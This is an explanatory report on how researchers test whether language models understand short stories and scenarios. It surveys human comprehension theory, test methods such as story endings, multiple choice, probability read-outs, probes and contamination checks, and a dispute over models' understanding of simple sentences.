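# How Reliably Language Models Understand Short Stories and Scenarios

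## What does it mean for a language model to understand a short story?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers often give them a vignette, a short invented scenario that is usually a few sentences long, and then ask a question or request a judgment. They may ask what happened, what a character believes, or what somebody ought to do. Psychologists use vignettes with people in the same way, and both uses assume that the reader understood the scenario before answering. If a model misunderstood the scenario, researchers can learn little about its values or abilities from its answer.

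### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, where a mechanism called attention lets the earlier text alter them. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then only the equipment if "baseball" came earlier. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this hundreds of times for an answer of several paragraphs.

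Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that its predictions fit real text better. This objective isn't specific to stories or characters, but predicting the next word of a story well can require information that no sentence states. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes a key out of a box that held only a key. The box is now empty, and a model that makes "empty" likely at the right point has in some form tracked the change.

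A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, as if writing an exam. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, makes the model answer. Developers commonly add a stage in which people rate the model's outputs and training favours the kind they preferred. Many recent models have also been trained to write out their reasoning before the final answer, a feature often sold as a thinking mode. The model is still predicting the next token, but each token becomes part of the text on which later tokens depend, so the model can list where every object is before it names the last location. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves results on logic and relational reasoning, though these tasks differ somewhat from reading a story.

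### What human readers do

Until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought of comprehension as building a mental copy of the text. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, trace the change to two 1983 books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. In the newer view, a reader uses the text and background knowledge to build a situation model, a running picture of who is where, what has happened and why. Van Dijk and Kintsch define it as the "cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" (quoted in Gernsbacher).

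A 1972 experiment by John Bransford and colleagues shows why psychologists wanted the idea. People listened to the sentence "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Later, many of them wrongly thought they had heard a version that ended in "beneath it". Other people heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log, and they rarely made this mistake. The change of wording is the same in both cases, but the scenes differ. A fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, while a fish that swims under turtles beside a log might not. The listeners had evidently remembered the scene rather than the exact wording.

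Kintsch's theory separates three levels of representation, which Graesser and Zwaan summarise as the exact wording, the textbase (the explicit content, stripped of its wording) and the situation model. A reader can have a correct textbase without much of a situation model. Kintsch and Rawson illustrate this in *Comprehension* with an instructional passage about heart valves. A reader who never connects the passage with the layout of the heart's chambers might recite it and correctly say it was about valves, but be unable to work out how the heart functions.

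Zwaan and Radvansky say that readers build a situation model by constantly updating it along five dimensions: time, space, causation, intention and the people involved. In their example, Peter takes an elevator to the fifth floor, and the next sentence begins "He went to talk to his professor". The reader links "he" to Peter, gives Peter a goal, adds a professor to the scene, and assumes that the time and place have not shifted, since nothing marks a shift. The reader probably also concludes that Peter is a student. When Peter knocks and the professor looks up, the reader treats the knock as the cause.

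Readers infer and keep track of only some of this. When told that Roger went to the grocery store, they infer that he wanted groceries but not that he drove there. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that people keep track of spatial layout unless asked to. Character traits do seem to stay available, since readers slow down when a character introduced as a vegetarian orders a hamburger several sentences later. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) adopts this kind of story for research on language models. It calls the skill involved global coherence, which means connecting a new sentence with something much earlier in the story and not only with the sentence before it.

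People can read much less carefully than the theory of situation models might suggest. Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues argued in *Good enough representations in language comprehension* (2002) that people often process language only in part and come away with an incomplete or even false meaning. Ferreira and Patson collect examples in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension* (2007). Asked how many of each type of animal Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although the ark was Noah's. Asked where the authorities should bury the survivors, most overlook that survivors are alive. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people say that Mary bathed the baby, though in this sentence Mary bathes herself. Ferreira and Patson report that people who were simply asked to recall the sentence also tended to make this mistake, so the question about Mary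 doesn't fully explain it. A large share of college students named the wrong attacker after hearing "the dog was bitten by the man".

On this account, people read only as closely as their task requires, and most tasks require little. Later experiments give the account mixed support, particularly its claim that readers leave ambiguities unresolved. But readers do make the basic errors, and those errors matter for any comparison with machines. People don't score perfectly, and Drożdż and Heilbron point out that researchers have to measure how well people do on a set of stories before they can interpret a model's result.

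### Understanding as performance

Whether a program could have a situation model, or understand anything, depends partly on what "understand" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of account in *Machine understanding*. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the thing understood, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind can also require, for instance, that the system's words have the right causal connection to real things, or that the system have subjective experience.

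Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks the answer up in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The second calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and gets 76% right. Few people would say that the first program understands falling objects better because it scores higher, and neither account of understanding implies that it does. The second program's formula contains the relation between time and distance, which satisfies the model-based view. It also works for times that are missing from the table, which satisfies the ability-based view. A language model that had seen a published story and the answers to the test questions in training would be like the first program, and testing it on a new story would reveal this.

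Sceptics often argue that a system trained only to continue text can have learned only which words go together. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution also has simple objectives, survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals with territories and social bonds. This is a good answer to the sceptics' inference, but showing that something comparable has happened in language models requires evidence about particular systems. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that it first identified Texas internally and then used that to reach Austin. Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating understanding as all or nothing, so that one failure on a task people find easy proves its absence. Most people would fail by that standard, because they miss the wrong name in the Moses question,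 which asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

From here on, this report uses "understand" in the ability-based sense, meaning that a model understands a story to the extent that it answers questions about it correctly, including when the story is new and when the wording varies. Whether it understands in some deeper sense remains open. Performance is an imperfect guide even to ability. Chen and colleagues point out that a poor test can hide an ability and a familiar one can exaggerate it. They also recommend that any claim about understanding specify what is understood, and "stories" is a very broad category.

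### One story, six kinds of question

The following vignette is short, but a reader can go wrong in it in several ways.

> Ruth put the last slice of plum cake into an empty blue tin and left to fetch her grandmother from the station. While she was away, her brother Anton ate the slice after carrying the tin from the kitchen to the pantry. Ruth came back and told her grandmother that she had earned some cake. Anton glanced at the clock and said, "The bakery is open until six."

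| What the question tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | What colour is the tin? | Blue |
| Implied fact | Did Ruth meet her grandmother? | Yes |
| Tracking of changes | Where is the tin at the end, and what is in it? | In the pantry, with nothing in it |
| Time order | What did Anton do first? | He carried the tin |
| Character's belief | Where will Ruth go to get the cake? | To the kitchen |
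| Unstated meaning | What is Anton letting them know? | The cake has gone, but they can still buy some |

A textbase is enough to answer the question about the tin's colour, because the model can copy the word from the story. The other answers require something closer to a situation model.

A story implies some facts more strongly than others. Ruth must have met her grandmother, because Ruth speaks to her on returning. Ruth was probably saving the slice for her grandmother, which is the sort of goal readers routinely infer. It is only a guess that the grandmother came by train, because the station could be a bus station. Fair questions about implied facts cover only facts that must be true.

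The question about order is there because the second sentence gives the events in reverse. Zwaan and Radvansky report that readers assume by default that a story tells events in the order they happened, and that readers understand a story less well when it does not. A reader who kept to this assumption would think Anton ate the cake in the kitchen and then carried away an empty tin.

Psychologists call the situation in the fifth row a false belief. In the classic test for children, which has the same structure, a character puts an object somewhere, another person moves it while the character is away, and the child says where the character will look. To answer correctly about Ruth, a reader has to know where the tin was, that it moved, that Ruth was out at the time, and that people do not see what happens in their absence. A mistake about any of these leads to the wrong answer, so a wrong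 answer about a belief need not come from a failure to represent beliefs. For example, Keller and Eisenmann describe language models that gave wrong answers about what a character believed was in a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated explicitly that a person can see through such a bag.

### Misreading, ambiguity, disagreement and format

When a model gives an answer the experimenter did not expect, it may have misread the story. A misreading is an answer that depends on a claim the text contradicts, or that ignores a fact the text states or clearly implies. "Ruth will look in the pantry, because she put the tin there" is a misreading, since Anton moved the tin.

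In the third sentence of the story, however, the person who has earned some cake could be Ruth or her grandmother. Kintsch and Rawson list the cues that people use to work out what a pronoun refers to, and here those cues conflict. Readers tend to match a pronoun with the noun in the same grammatical role, which favours Ruth, but plausibility perhaps favours the grandmother, who has just finished a journey. Either answer is reasonable, and so is the reply that the text leaves it open. Ferreira and Patson suggest that people may never resolve such a sentence if nothing depends on the answer. If an experimenter wrote the line with the grandmother in mind and scores "Ruth" as an error, that score reflects a flaw in the vignette.

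People who agree on the facts of a story can still disagree about moral questions because they weigh those facts differently. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how wrong it was of Anton to eat the slice, one respondent may say 2 because nothing suggests that anyone had told him to leave it alone. Another may say 6 because people should ask before taking the last piece. A third respondent who says 2 "because there was plenty of cake left" has misread the story, but can't be distinguished from the first by their ratings alone. A respondent who says 6 because Ruth had forbidden Anton to touch the tin is harder to classify. Nothing in the text contradicts this, so it doesn't meet the definition of a misreading, but the rating is based on a fact that isn't in the story.

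Finally, a model can have the right answer but give it in the wrong form. If the instructions ask for one word and the model writes a paragraph that ends with Ruth opening a kitchen cupboard, an automatic scorer may mark it wrong. Drożdż and Heilbron measured how large such an effect can be in OLMo 2, a family of openly published models, using short narratives in which people move objects. In one test, the model had to name an object's final location. The other test was a probability read-out, which compares how likely the model finds the right and wrong continuations without asking it a question. Instruction tuning raised scores on the first test by as much as 52.4 percentage points but brought no general improvement on the second, where the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Before instruction tuning, the models did no better than chance when they had to name the location.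 Their answers alone would have suggested that they could not follow the stories, even though the smallest model usually favoured the right location in the read-out.

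## How is a model's comprehension tested?

The OLMo 2 models that Drożdż and Heilbron tested seemed unable to follow a story in one test and fairly good at it in another. Researchers test comprehension in six main ways, any of which can overstate or understate a model's ability. Four problems recur: the test items may be in the training data, the model may guess answers without using the passage, another model may grade the answers incorrectly, and people and models may take the test under different conditions.

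### Choosing a story's ending

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a model sees the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and has to pick the one that makes sense. Paid online workers wrote short everyday stories. Workers then read the first four sentences of some of these stories and wrote one right ending and one wrong one. In one item, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that they become good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hates her roommate. Random guessing would score 50%, and the best system the team tried scored 58.5%. The team expected any system with a high score to have "some level of deeper story understanding".

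A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, got 72.4% with a simple statistical classifier that was given only the endings. It used their length and the short sequences of words and letters in them. The same worker had written both endings to each story, but people evidently write differently when they have to write a wrong ending. The wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", which appears in Karen's wrong ending.

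Stronger systems could also use such clues. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a system based on BERT, an early language model, scored 90.1% when given the whole story and 80.6% when given only the endings. On a revised version of the test, it scored 82.0% and 69.1%. Including the story therefore added about 10 points on the original test and 13 on the revision.

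### Multiple choice, with and without the passage

In a typical multiple-choice prompt, such as the one in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), the model sees a passage, a question and four lettered options, and must answer with a letter. Researchers can instead attach each option to the text separately and treat the one the model finds most probable as its answer. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that popular tests differ in which method they use. A model that sees the options together can compare them and rule some out, but when it scores each one alone, irrelevant features such as length can affect the result. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, was right 72% of the time when the correct option was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

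Chizhov and colleagues studied HellaSwag, a popular test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description of an activity. *NarraBench* (2025), a survey of 78 tests, estimates that about a quarter of HellaSwag's items contain a story. Chizhov and colleagues deleted the descriptions, leaving only the four continuations. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, still chose correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 92% when it had the description and 25% for random guessing. On average, the models they tested made the same choice with and without the description 68% of the time.

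Models could answer correctly without the description because of the wrong options. A 2018 language model wrote them, and many are absurd, such as a tip to improve the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the models often gave the same *wrong* answer with and without the description.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) asked how much reading the popular reading tests require. More recently, *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports that, on five reading tests, models given neither the passage nor the question scored higher than they would have by always picking the most common answer. Guessing is much harder when the model has to supply the answer itself. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), OLMo 2 13B, without the passage, correctly answered 61% of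 the yes-or-no questions in one test but only 6% of the questions in another, which required a phrase from the passage.

Researchers should run the test both with and without the passage, because the score with the passage can't by itself separate reading from guessing. A model that scores high without the passage may still use it when it has one. Qwen, for example, scored 22 points higher when given the descriptions.

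### Free answers and the models that mark them

If the model writes its own answer, it can't eliminate wrong options, but somebody has to decide whether the answer is right. An older method counts the words the answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "in the pantry", the wrong answer "in the kitchen" shares two words out of three, while the correct answer "where Anton left it" shares none.

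Many researchers now use another model to mark the answers. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) describes such a procedure for questions about stories. The marking model receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and judges the new answer five times. Its instructions are to accept different wording and to reject answers that are only partly correct. It doesn't receive the story, so if the reference answer is incomplete, it may well reject a correct answer that the story supports. *NarraBench* objects more generally to tests that allow only one answer, since readers can reasonably interpret a story in different ways, just as readers of Ruth's story can disagree about who earned the cake.

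In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) asked 20 open models to fill in missing sentences in stories, news and encyclopedia articles, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the results. To check these ratings, two people rated 300 of the same texts. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.60 and 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Hossain and colleagues consider this close to the two people's agreement with each other, which was 0.65, but they measured that agreement with a different statistic, so the numbers aren't comparable.

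Which model ranked first also depended on the choice of marker. GPT-4.1-mini rated Gemma 2 2B highest, although several much larger models came closer to the original wording. Rating how well a sentence fits a story is harder than checking an answer about where a tin is, so models are probably better at marking answers to simple factual questions.

### Probability read-outs and the demands of answering

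For a probability read-out, a researcher might give the model Ruth's story followed by "Ruth went to get the cake from the", and compare the probabilities the model gives "kitchen" and "pantry" as the next word. Hu and Frank (2024) argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that this can reveal knowledge a model doesn't show when it answers a question.

Hu and Frank draw on research on children to argue that a test can miss an ability if it also requires other skills. Infants aged six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank call challenges unrelated to the ability being tested "task demands". They predicted that these would cause more trouble for less capable models, as they do for younger children.

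Hu and Frank gave 13 open models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding versions of the same tasks. One task was to predict the last word of a short passage. For example, a passage about someone eating breakfast under a tree ends with "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". In the more demanding version, they asked the model which word was most likely to come next. In the less demanding version, they directly measured the probability the model gave to "coffee". Another task compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, including some based on a study by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues that had found models poor at judging grammar. Hu and Frank also used number puzzles and trick questions to compare free answers with a choice among fixed options.

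The models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This effect of size was statistically significant in every task except the trick questions, though the Pythia models showed little of it. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on word prediction and the number puzzles at ten points during its training. Each ability showed up earlier in training on the less demanding versions.

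Hu and Frank use arithmetic to answer the objection that these versions are simply easier. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning a sum into a word problem adds a different kind of difficulty. The reply is sound, but luck may explain part of the gap on the number puzzles, because a model is more likely to guess correctly from fixed options than when it has to produce its own answer. Luck can't explain the gap on grammar, because both versions offered a choice between two sentences.

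A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the model is small. But whatever causes the errors, they still affect an experimenter who wants to use the model's answers about a vignette. Read-outs require access to the model's probabilities, so Hu and Frank left out models that companies offer only through an online service.

Read-outs have errors of their own, because some phrases are probable in any story. When Schwartz and colleagues used a small neural network to choose the more probable ending in the Story Cloze Test, it got only 55% right. They then divided each ending's probability after the story by its probability without the story:

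p(ending | story) / p(ending)

This favours endings that the story makes more likely, and it raised the score to 67.7%.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two texts that differ in one detail, which should change the answer to a question about them. Suppose that in one version Ruth is at the station when Anton moves the tin from the kitchen to the pantry, and in the other she is standing next to him. A reader who is asked where Ruth thinks the tin is should say "the kitchen" for the first version and "the pantry" for the second. A model that always names the original place gets half of these questions right, but it gets no credit if researchers require both answers to be correct.

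It is hard to write test items that differ only in what is being tested. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to possible and impossible events. Yi-1.5-9B, an open Chinese model, gave a higher probability to the possible event in 96% of pairs when that event was typical. The figure fell to 23% when the possible event was unusual and involved an unrelated word, while the impossible one involved a related word. A similar error would be to find it more probable that Ruth kept a cake in its icing than in a violin case. A test that used only typical events would have missed the problem, since a model could pass it by picking words that go together.

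### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about a story, such as whether the tin is empty, from the numbers computed inside a model as it reads the story. If the probe succeeds on new stories, those numbers carry information about that fact. De Langis and colleagues, who adopted the vegetarian stories, have trained probes to detect incoherence.

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the fact, and the model may not use the information even if it is there. Using a related method, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) encountered the first problem in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. They found thousands of individual signals inside GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that grew stronger as a text became more like a story, but many respond to punctuation, according to automatically written descriptions. One signal in Gemma,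 described as responding to "punctuation and sentence endings", correlated at 0.86 with how story-like a text was.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models used these signals by switching them off. This impaired Gemma and Llama's story completion more than switching off the same number of random signals did, without comparable harm on science questions. The test is better evidence that the models use the signals than a probe's accuracy is, but we can't tell from it what the signals represent.

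### Test items in the training data

A model may answer test items from memory if they were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. They usually check for it by searching the training data for matching text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes the 50-character strings that start at each word of a test item and calculates what share of them also appear in a large collection of training text. It labels an item "clean" if the share is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. This kind of search misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. A match may also matter less than it seems to, because the data can contain the passage without the question or the answer.

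Rewording questions is another way to check whether a model has memorized them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points on 100 MMLU questions reworded to refer to their subject indirectly. Indirect questions may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

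Testing models on new stories keeps them from relying on memorized ones. For *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) wrote a program that generates random stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 always answered correctly on the best-known false-belief story, in which Anne moves Sally's toy. On random stories of the same length, they were right 75% and 87% of the time, respectively. Memory may well have helped with the Sally and Anne story, but the random stories are also less natural and concern people's movements rather than a hidden toy, which could explain some of the difference.

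In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) separated memory from guessing more directly, using pairs of sentences instead of stories. The model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In a well-known test of this type, words such as "not" and "never" often give away a contradiction. The researchers made 316 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, some in the style of that test and others without its clues, and deleted all the nouns. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the pairs with clues and 37% to 57% on the others. When the researchers instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed the clues, the seven models they tested did better on the pairs written without clues.

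No model could have seen the new pairs, so memory can't explain this pattern. With the full text, all eight models also got 93% to 98% of the clue-free pairs right, so they could draw the inference, but the old test couldn't show whether they had.

### Unequal conditions for people and models

A model's score often appears next to a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. Mostafazadeh and colleagues give a human score of 100% on the Story Cloze Test, but this follows from how they chose the items. Three people rated every story with each of its endings, and the team kept an item only if all three gave the top rating to the right ending and the middle rating to the wrong one. That left 3,742 of 13,500 items. Getachew and Saparov's human baseline of 96% comes from 12 university students, who are probably better than average at such puzzles.

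The test procedure can also put either people or models at a disadvantage. Someone who hears a story once has to remember it, while a model can still see the whole text when it answers. Hu and Frank give the example of a psychologist who measures how quickly people react to a word. If a model is instead asked an explicit question about that word, only the model faces the extra demand of answering a question. In a fair comparison, people and models get the same text and question, and either both can look back at the text or neither can.

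### SCOP: the answer and the sentences behind it

A correct answer may come from the wrong part of a text. To check for this, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (*SCOP*, 2025) asked models to give an answer and identify the sentences that support it. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, all since replaced by newer models, on 4,682 items from 12 collections that include children's stories, news and encyclopedia articles.

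SCOP tests five comprehension skills. Locating means finding the one sentence that answers a question, such as where a girl called Jenny wants to travel. Inferring means combining information from several sentences. For example, to say where the author of the play *Hannibal and Scipio* studied, a reader needs one sentence that names the author as Thomas Nabbes and another that says Nabbes went to Exeter College. A model could skip a step by searching for the words "educated at". The other three skills, which concern the whole text, are putting missing sentences back, placing subheadings and picking out the key sentences.

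Xiao and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B could answer without the text. They report removing more than 90% of the 37,023 questions in the original collections, but they rejected some of those for other reasons, so the percentage doesn't measure how many questions the models could answer by guessing.

A model got credit for its supporting sentences only if they matched the answer key exactly. On average, the models' sentences matched for 93.6% of locating questions and 37.4% of inferring questions. The models averaged 31.0% on the whole-text tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 44% on inferring questions, slightly below Llama's 47%.

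The inconsistency score is the percentage of all questions on which a model gave the correct answer but the wrong sentences.

| Model | Locating | Inferring | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 12.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5% | 19.7% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 18.3% | 16.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 4.3% | 22.5% | 18.2 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models resort to shortcuts when they can't find all the sentences they need. In their tests, models named the wrong sentences for 5% to 7% of locating questions and 53% to 68% of inferring questions. When models named the wrong sentences, they still answered correctly 47% to 66% of the time on locating questions, but only 20% to 37% of the time on inferring questions. The inconsistency score is higher for inferring questions because models name the wrong sentences far more often, not because they are more likely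 to answer correctly when they do.

Some of the selections marked wrong may be nearly right, because one extra or missing sentence counts as a failure. Such failures are more likely when the answer needs several sentences. The answer key also has errors. When three people checked a sample of items, all three accepted 81% of them. A model may also name sentences other than the ones that led to its answer. Xiao and colleagues say that the models fall short of experts, but they give no human scores on these tasks.

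When researchers gave four models the correct supporting sentences, all four answered more of the questions that required inference correctly, so finding those sentences was evidently part of the difficulty. Asking a model for the supporting sentence along with its answer will catch some misreadings that the answer alone would not reveal.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it can show | Typical error |
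|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ending | The model prefers a sensible continuation | The style of the ending gives it away |
| Multiple choice | The model can recognise the right answer | The model guesses from the options or from general knowledge |
| Free answers | The model can produce the answer itself | The marker rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one |
| Probability read-out | The model favours the right continuation, even if it answers questions badly | Common or related words make the wrong continuation more probable |
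| Matched pair | The model's answer depends on the detail that matters | The two texts differ in some other way as well |
| Probe | The model's internal activity carries certain information | The probe tracks something else, or the model doesn't use the information |
| Answer with supporting sentences | The model can point to the evidence for its answer | The key is too strict, or the model names sentences it didn't use |

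## Do models understand simple sentences worse than people do?

A dispute that began in 2024 centres on unequal test conditions. One group of researchers reported that people understood simple sentences far better than seven leading models did. A second group gave the same sentences to new participants and newer models, and concluded that some models did at least as well as people. The groups disagree about whether people should be allowed to reread a text before they answer, and about which answers are correct.

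### Forty questions about who did what

Dentella, Günther and colleagues wrote 40 short texts, each with a yes-or-no question, for *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024). One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, which she did. Half the texts name three people and half name five, and "yes" is the right answer to half the questions. To keep the language easy, the team chose common verbs such as "hug" and "cook" and left out pronouns and negation.

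Dentella and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B and Mixtral 8x7B between December 2023 and February 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times when told to use one word. The 400 human participants, all native English speakers, each answered half of the questions three times, with the text and question on the screen together. The paper reports 26,680 answers in total, but the 1,680 from models and 24,000 from people that it describes add up to 25,680.

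The researchers scored accuracy and stability separately. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. Stability measures whether a model's three answers to the same question agree, right or wrong, so a model that denies three times that Mary deceived Lucy is stable on that question. Gemini was stable on 80% of questions, but many of its stable answers were wrong. The scoring rules gave the models some leeway. When a model did not follow the instruction to answer in one word, the researchers scored only the first relevant part of its answer. When answers could be any length, they accepted an answer with no clear error even if it never quite gave the correct one.

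As a group, the models did not score significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their individual scores varied widely. Bard scored below 50%, Llama 2 and Falcon scored 66%, and GPT-4 scored 83%. The group average therefore depends on which models were tested, and it does not describe GPT-4's performance. Dentella and colleagues also point out that 51 participants answered everything correctly, which GPT-4 did not, but neither did the other 349 participants.

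They concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language", perhaps because the models have no operation that combines grammar with meaning. Some of the errors are clear misreadings. One text was "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck". When asked whether anyone had read to Franck, Gemini replied that the answer was unclear, partly because the text didn't specify what John was reading. But the text states that John read to Franck.

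### The reply from a second group

In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) argued that the original study had overestimated people and underestimated models. Jennifer Hu, one of the team, and Michael Frank had earlier argued that demanding tests hide what models know. The journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds newer models and a larger check of the scoring.

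The team asked 120 people the 40 questions. Half saw each text and its question on the same page and got 85.2% right. The others saw the question only after the text had disappeared, and got 73.0% right. Falcon's original one-word answers were 76% correct and GPT-4's were 81% correct, so both models did better than people who could not reread and worse than those who could. OpenAI's o1-mini, which the preprint also calls o1, scored 100%, as did GPT-5 when the team tested it in December 2025. Both of these models reason at length before they answer.

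Even with the text in view, the new participants did worse than those in the original study, who averaged 90%. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the gap to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they say the original study counted towards accuracy. Dentella and colleagues say they excluded these checks. Even if the original study did count them, they would explain little of the gap, since perfect scores on 5% of the trials would raise an average of 85.2% by less than one point.

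The reply also compares the probabilities Llama 2 70B assigned to "Yes" and "No" after each question. The model favoured the right word on all 40, whereas a model that always favoured the same word would have scored only 50%. Llama 2 therefore had the information it needed to answer the questions it got wrong.

Rakshit and colleagues also object to the stability scores. They infer from the recorded answers that earlier questions and answers were still in the models' context when a question was repeated. A model might then treat the repetition as a hint that its first answer was wrong. People may draw the same conclusion when somebody repeats a question, but participants in an online experiment probably realise that the repetition is automatic.

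### Did anyone kiss Mary?

The reply's main example begins "Cleo kissed Alice and Alice was kissed by Mary." The next sentence adds that Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice, and the question is "In this context, was Mary kissed?" Nobody in the text kisses Mary, so the answer in the key is no.

However, the text doesn't rule out that someone kissed Mary. A reader who answers "no" has to assume that the text mentions every kiss, and one who answers "yes" has to assume that people who receive a kiss usually return it. A model that answered "yes, because Cleo probably kissed her back" would have guessed, without misreading the text, at something it neither states nor contradicts.

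Mixtral did answer "yes", but it gave a different reason. It suggested that Mary "might have witnessed or joined the act" when Cleo kissed Alice, and argued that Mary must have taken part in kissing because she kissed Alice. Goldberg and colleagues treat this as a sound justification that the original study wrongly rejected. That is generous, because Mary's kissing someone doesn't mean that someone kissed Mary, and the question was meant to test that distinction. Llama 2 answered "no" to the same question, which matches the key, but explained that Mary had received the kisses rather than given them and "therefore" was not kissed. Goldberg and colleagues also count this as a scoring error, but the explanation reverses who kissed whom and then contradicts itself, so the original score seems defensible.

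The difficulty with kissing affects much of the test, because 40% of the questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. People made significantly more errors on these questions in both groups' experiments, and so did Bard and Gemini. Dentella and colleagues had acknowledged that some people might read "kiss" as mutual.

This can explain only part of the results. The original participants averaged 90%, so they must have given the expected answer to at least 75% of the questions with these verbs, even if all their errors were on those questions. Most people evidently took the questions literally. A model that got all of these questions wrong and every other one right would still score 60%, well above Bard's result.

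The scoring of the free-length answers is a more serious problem. In the preprint, two people rescored them and found that the original team had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly. For the journal version, 350 online participants judged all 840 answers, with at least five people per question. Rakshit and colleagues overruled the original score only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers (22.7%) from wrong to right and 54 (6.4%) from right to wrong, which would raise the models' combined accuracy at free length by about 16 percentage points.

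Some of the original scores were plain mistakes. Falcon correctly wrote that Molly had laughed at Andrew but got no credit. In another case, the text was "Molly saw Mary hugging John and Molly was hugged by Mary". Asked whether Molly hugged John, a Mistral model replied that the text didn't provide enough information. The original team marked this wrong, although their rule was to accept answers without a clear error.

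The new judges often disagreed with one another, though. They reached 80% agreement with the original score on only 32.7% of the answers, and on nearly 40% they had no such majority for or against it. The one-word answers are better evidence because they need much less interpretation. GPT-4 scored 81% on those, close to people who could see the text, while the weaker models scored much lower.

### Is it fair to stop people from rereading?

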